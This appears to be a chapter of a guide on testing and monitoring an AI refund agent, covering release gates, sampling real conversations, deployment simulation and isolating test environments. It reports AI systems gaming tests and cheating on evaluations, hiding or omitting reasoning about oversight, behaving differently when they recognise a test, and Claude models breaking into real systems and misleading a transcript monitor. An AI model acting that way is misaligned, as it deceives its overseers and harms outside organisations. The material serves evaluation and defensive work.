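Continuous human guidance didn't prevent the problem either. Claude Opus 4.6 had that guidance when it wrote another C compiler using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed that whole suite and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures were on programs with errors, which a compiler should reject. The original suite had tested only whether correct programs ran properly, so it couldn't catch a compiler that accepted faulty ones. A refund agent built using only tests with valid claims could similarly pay buyers it should refuse.

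Models differ widely in how often they game tests, which matters when a team chooses one to edit its prompts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward-hacking rates from a tracker by the security company Gray Swan: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. The rates depend heavily on the tasks, and neither report describes a test of prompt editing. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher on CheatBench, says explicit instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

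The team also has to decide how to count a pass that an agent got by gaming the test. The evaluator METR faced this problem when it estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. In tests against a behaviour specification, a gamed pass should count as a failure because the agent hasn't shown the required behaviour.

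A team can also keep each shortcut it discovers as a permanent check on its test suite. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing wrong solutions based on foreseeable shortcuts and keeping the tests that catch them. The shop could store the prompt that makes the agent decline only headphones, run the suite on it after every change to the tests, and add late requests for other products until the suite rejects it.

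## Release gates, monitoring and the gap between tests and real use

A team that trusts its test suite can use the results to decide whether to ship a new version. Testing gets harder after release. For example, the shop's second rule requires the agent to pass suspected fraud to a person. The team can test this rule before release with invented fraudsters, but after release it doesn't know which of the real buyers are committing fraud.

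### The gate before release

A release gate blocks a version from shipping unless its test results meet a set standard. Teams usually put the gate in their continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests a program after each change to its code. ASSERT stores its results in local files that a CI system can read without a hosted service. Microsoft recommends running ASSERT in CI as a regression test and offers a ready-made GitHub Action, a script that runs on the code-hosting site GitHub.

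NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* describes a simple gate. The CI system tests the new version, compares its score with a baseline, and rejects the change if the score has dropped by more than a set amount. NVIDIA gives three example settings:

| Use | Largest drop allowed | Runs per problem | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 10 points | 1 | Up to 50 |
| Standard gate | 5 points | 2 | Up to 100 |
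| High confidence | 3 points | 4 | All |

Suppose the shop uses the standard setting with 100 cases, and its agent passes each case 90% of the time. If the new version is equally good, the gate still rejects it about 4% of the time. If the new version's true pass rate has fallen to 85%, the gate rejects it slightly less than half the time. NVIDIA's tool can add McNemar's test to help separate real drops from noise.

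The gate also needs separate limits for failures on fraud cases and for over-refusals, because an overall score can hide either. If 10 of the 100 cases involve fraud and the new version fails four that the old one passed, the overall score falls by only four points and the version ships.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of results from its own tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Neither report names the evaluations or gives a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed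 threshold or managers made a judgement. The decision shows that test results can block a flagship product, but we don't know how the model would have behaved with customers because it never reached them.

### Why a pass is not a compliance certificate

Microsoft warns against treating an evaluation of this kind as a compliance certification. Besides the weaknesses of vague specifications and model judges, it notes that invented conversations can miss failures that only appear in production. ASSERT's documentation says that results also depend on the scenarios, tools and environment, and recommends treating a single run as a reason to investigate rather than as definitive.

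A more basic reason is that the suite compares the agent with the shop's policy, which may itself be unlawful. If the law gives buyers of faulty goods more than 30 days to claim a refund, an agent that passes every test of rule 3 will consistently break the law. According to ASSERT's documentation, the team that uses it is responsible for complying with laws, contracts and industry standards.

Microsoft also says that such tests can't replace human review or telemetry, the data that a system records while people use it.

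### Scoring real conversations

Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, has said that teams can use ASSERT during development, right after deployment and for continuous monitoring. In its June 2026 announcement, however, Microsoft presents ASSERT as a development tool and Foundry's rubric evaluator as the one for measuring quality in production. Whichever tool the shop chooses, it should use the same rubric before and after release. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference between the two rates comes from the agent or from the rubric.

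A test scenario records that the buyer is a thief, and a judge can read this. A real trace contains only the messages, the tool calls and their results. The rubric for rule 2 therefore has to rely on evidence that exists in both:

- **True (violation):** the trace contains a sign of fraud listed in the shop's guidelines, and the agent paid without calling `hand_to_person`
- **False:** the trace contains no listed sign, or the agent handed the case over, or it paid nothing

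The resulting rate measures how well the agent follows the guidelines, not how much fraud it stops. The shop may learn weeks later that a buyer was a thief, when the account's real owner complains. These complaints can reveal warning signs missing from the guidelines, but they cover only thefts that somebody noticed.

#### Drawing the sample

Scoring every conversation can be expensive, so teams usually score a sample. A uniform random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate but contains few cases of fraud. A preview feature in Foundry instead selects the most informative live traces. This is a good way to find problems, but the share of violations among traces picked for looking suspicious is a poor estimate of the share among all traces.

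Stratified sampling can do both jobs. The team divides the conversations into groups, samples the risky groups more heavily, and weights each group by its real size. Suppose the shop handles 50,000 refund conversations a month, and in 1,000 of them someone had recently changed the account's email address, card or delivery address. The team scores 400 conversations from each group:

| Group | Conversations | Scored | Violations found | Estimate for the month |
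|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent account change | 1,000 | 400 | 12 | 30 |
| No recent change | 49,000 | 400 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 365 |

The second group has other signs of fraud, such as a buyer who wants the money sent to a friend's card. Even with no violations found in 400 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, which would mean far more violations than the team found in the risky group. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the group that looks clean. To reduce it, the team should score more of those conversations or find a quick way to pick out the suspicious ones.

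Even large companies cannot reliably find very rare failures by sampling conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

#### Noticing that customers have changed

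An agent's violation rate can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose it violates its specification in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of conversations that follow an account change. If a data breach raises the share of post-change conversations from 2% to 10%, the overall violation rate rises from about 1.2% to 1.9%.

OpenAI has seen the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour vary more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, so customers weren't necessarily the only cause.

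The shop can track the size of each group and compare violation rates within groups. It can also count the conversations that fit none of its behaviour classes, because a rise suggests a new kind of request. If the overall violation rate jumps, the team can rerun the frozen suite on the current agent. An unchanged result would suggest that the customers or the shop's data changed, rather than the agent.

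### Monitoring detects and runtime rules block

A judge scores a trace after the refund has gone out, whereas a runtime rule acts before the payment. The Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's standard for such rules, has checkpoints for the user's input, the model, the agent's state, its tool calls and its output. The shop could use the tool checkpoint to block `issue_refund` for seven days after any account change and send the request to a person.

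This rule would catch the thief with a new card, but it would also delay refunds for honest customers who had just moved house. The shop needs monitoring to measure how often that happens and to find frauds that the rule doesn't cover. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), a talk scheduled for December, presents ASSERT and the control standard as parts of one loop, in which evidence from production leads to stricter or better runtime policies.

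Monitoring can run on a sample, but a blocking rule has to check every relevant call, add little delay and have few false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of clean runs is tolerable if a person reviews the flags, but if the same judge were used to block refunds, it would stop one valid refund in 20.

### Turning an incident into a permanent test

Suppose monitoring reveals that the agent paid $180 to a thief who had changed the phone number on an account. The fraud guidelines didn't mention phone numbers. The shop could turn this into a test as follows:

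1. Save the trace and the state of the database, and decide whether the agent broke a rule or the rule was incomplete. Here, the owner of the policy adds phone numbers to the guidelines.
2. Replace the names, addresses and card details with invented ones, and rebuild the situation in the test database.
3. Run the scenario several times on the version that made the mistake. If that version never fails, the scenario has probably lost whatever caused the incident.
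4. Add a similar case with the opposite answer, such as an honest buyer who changed their phone number a year ago and should get a refund.
5. Fix the agent, run the whole suite and keep both cases in it.

Foundry's preview tools can convert production traces into test datasets and replay a trace step by step. Converted traces still need checking, because they may omit something the agent relied on, such as a timeout from a refund tool.

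A suite built from incidents is useful for finding regressions, but it exaggerates how often the agent fails. OpenAI built the "production benchmarks" it reported for GPT-5.4 around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Optimising an agent against past incidents could also favour models that behave badly only where nobody is likely to notice. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into evaluations and then improve their models on them. The concern is mainly about training, but a team that edits prompts should also keep some incident cases hidden from whoever does the editing.

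### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

To find out whether tests predict behaviour in use, a developer can make a forecast before release and check it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They call their method deployment simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
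2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and measure how often it occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the production results. They compared the method with two alternatives, which were testing on "challenging prompts" (real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave) and assuming that each rate would stay the same.

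| Measure | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, for rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (challenging prompts) |
| More accurate GPT-5.4 rate, for prohibited content | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (challenging prompts) |
| More accurate GPT-5.4 rate, for all misbehaviour | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (no change) |
| More accurate GPT-5.4 rate, for rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 (no change) |

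The first row covers only 13 comparisons, and its result is not significant at the 5% level (McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.13). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was not significantly better than a forecast of no change. That forecast is hard to beat when rates are similar for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor, as many were. The method seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

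OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

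The shop could try the same thing with last month's conversations, stopping each one at a message from the buyer and letting the March agent take over. But the February agent shaped everything before that point. If it had already handed a suspected thief to a human employee, the shop can't tell from that conversation whether the March agent would have done so. The shop should therefore stop some conversations early, before the February agent had made its decision.

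Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply in the ChatGPT study. They found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns in early experiments, but it may help when testing an agent whose mistakes depend on a long series of steps.

#### Simulating the tools

A new agent can't repeat last month's tool calls on live systems, because it might make real payments. Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They used a language model to simulate the tool results, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

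To measure realism, another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a strong result, although a better discriminator might still find differences. For the shop, the equivalent aids would be a copy of each order as it stood on the day of the conversation and examples of real errors from the payment service.

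### Models that recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. Twelve models were shown transcripts from 413 evaluation runs and 333 real conversations and asked which kind each was. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

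Some of this ability may come from recognising writing style. In a separate experiment with real conversations, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in realism ratings. Every model rated conversations with Claude as the most realistic. Rewriting the last few messages with another model did not remove the effect. To check whether its scenarios look artificial, a team should therefore compare them with real conversations by the same agent.

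Williams and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using GPT-5.2 to write the replies in every condition:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

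The simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones. But this was the easiest case for the method, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues those of its predecessor.

#### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined, but this alone doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

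The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers in a betting task. The bias fell greatly when the prompt included a note that it was part of an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks someone is observing it.

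These results don't necessarily conflict. An explicit note may work as an instruction to be careful, while a suspicion may not. The effect probably also depends on the behaviour being tested. A model that recognises a test may show less bias than it would in real use, but recognising the test won't help it work out whether day 30 is inside the refund period.

The shop can measure the effect of such a note by running the same cases with and without it. If the violation rate is lower with the note, the team should be wary of its test results. If the rate doesn't change, the agent may ignore such cues or may have already recognised the test.

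Counting how often a model mentions tests in its reasoning is easier, but the count can be misleading. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of the tests or only less likely to mention them. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its older model o3. In a test where the model could falsify logs, later training reduced reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

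#### Making scenarios more realistic

The count is more useful for finding unrealistic tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which suggests that those prompts looked contrived. According to the report, a model may also know it is being tested without saying so.

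In OpenAI's tests, the giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The shop's equivalents might be a buyer called "Test Customer", order number 12345 or a tool named `mock_refund`. A request for exactly $200.01 also looks odd, unless it is the total for ordinary items, such as a $149.99 coffee grinder and $50.02 of filters.

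To find other giveaways, the team can mix 100 test transcripts with 100 real ones, ask a model to separate them, and read its reasons. The team can then fix the common giveaways and repeat the exercise. Starting tests with the opening messages of real conversations would also help make simulated buyers less excessively polite.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

An agent that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, because it assumes its actions have no consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

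| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a stolen login to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real |
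| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its intended target by accident, could not abort the task, and entered another organisation's systems |

The mistakes varied between models. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless, and that some had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

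Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. When it added a record showing that Opus 4.7's target was a long-established business, the model still acted against the target in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. None of the original prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. For the shop, these results suggest writing the limits of a test into the prompt and the tools' responses, although such text can't replace a closed network.

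#### Why the repeat tests are hard to interpret

Anthropic turned the incidents into standard pre-release tests. Its earlier audits had not revealed a risk of behaviour this severe, and Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being a simulation and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In a simulated version with 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

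In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models are probably more careful, since they were also less likely to act harmfully when they thought the environment was fake. But the test can't show what they would do if they were sure their surroundings were real. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use, and the auditing model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting incidents.

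#### Which controls would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also tested its safeguards on the first three incidents. One safeguard, the auto-mode classifier in its coding tool Claude Code, checks each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

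A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situations as not real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The agent could mislead the shop's judge in the same way by writing that a suspicious buyer was "obviously a test account". It would be safer to score each fraud case again without the agent's reasoning and have a person review any case where the verdicts differ.

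Searching old traces isn't fully reliable either. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million found no further cases of similar severity.

### Isolating the test environment

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A refund agent is far less dangerous than a model told to break into computers, but its tests need the same kind of protection. At the shop, the precautions in ASSERT's documentation could look like this:

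| Precaution | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Isolated systems | A separate database and a payment service that cannot move money |
| Restricted credentials | Logins that work only on the test systems and expire after the run |
| Synthetic data | Invented buyers, addresses and cards |
| Safeguards for logs and outside actions | No outgoing email, and restricted access to stored traces, which may contain personal data |

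Each precaution limits the damage if another one fails. For example, if someone connects the test agent to the live payment service by mistake, the agent's test login won't work there. The team should also check that the isolation works. One way is to have a small program try to reach an outside website before every run, and to cancel the run if the program succeeds. Anthropic now has monitors that stop a run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

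Some tests need a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that had deliberately given it access. Teams running such tests have to rely on narrow permissions and on controls that check each action before it happens.

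The agent also needs a working way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort when its task became impossible, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and the model looked for other targets. The shop's suite should include some requests that the agent can't complete, such as a refund while the payment service is down, and pass the agent if it says it can't complete the request and stops.
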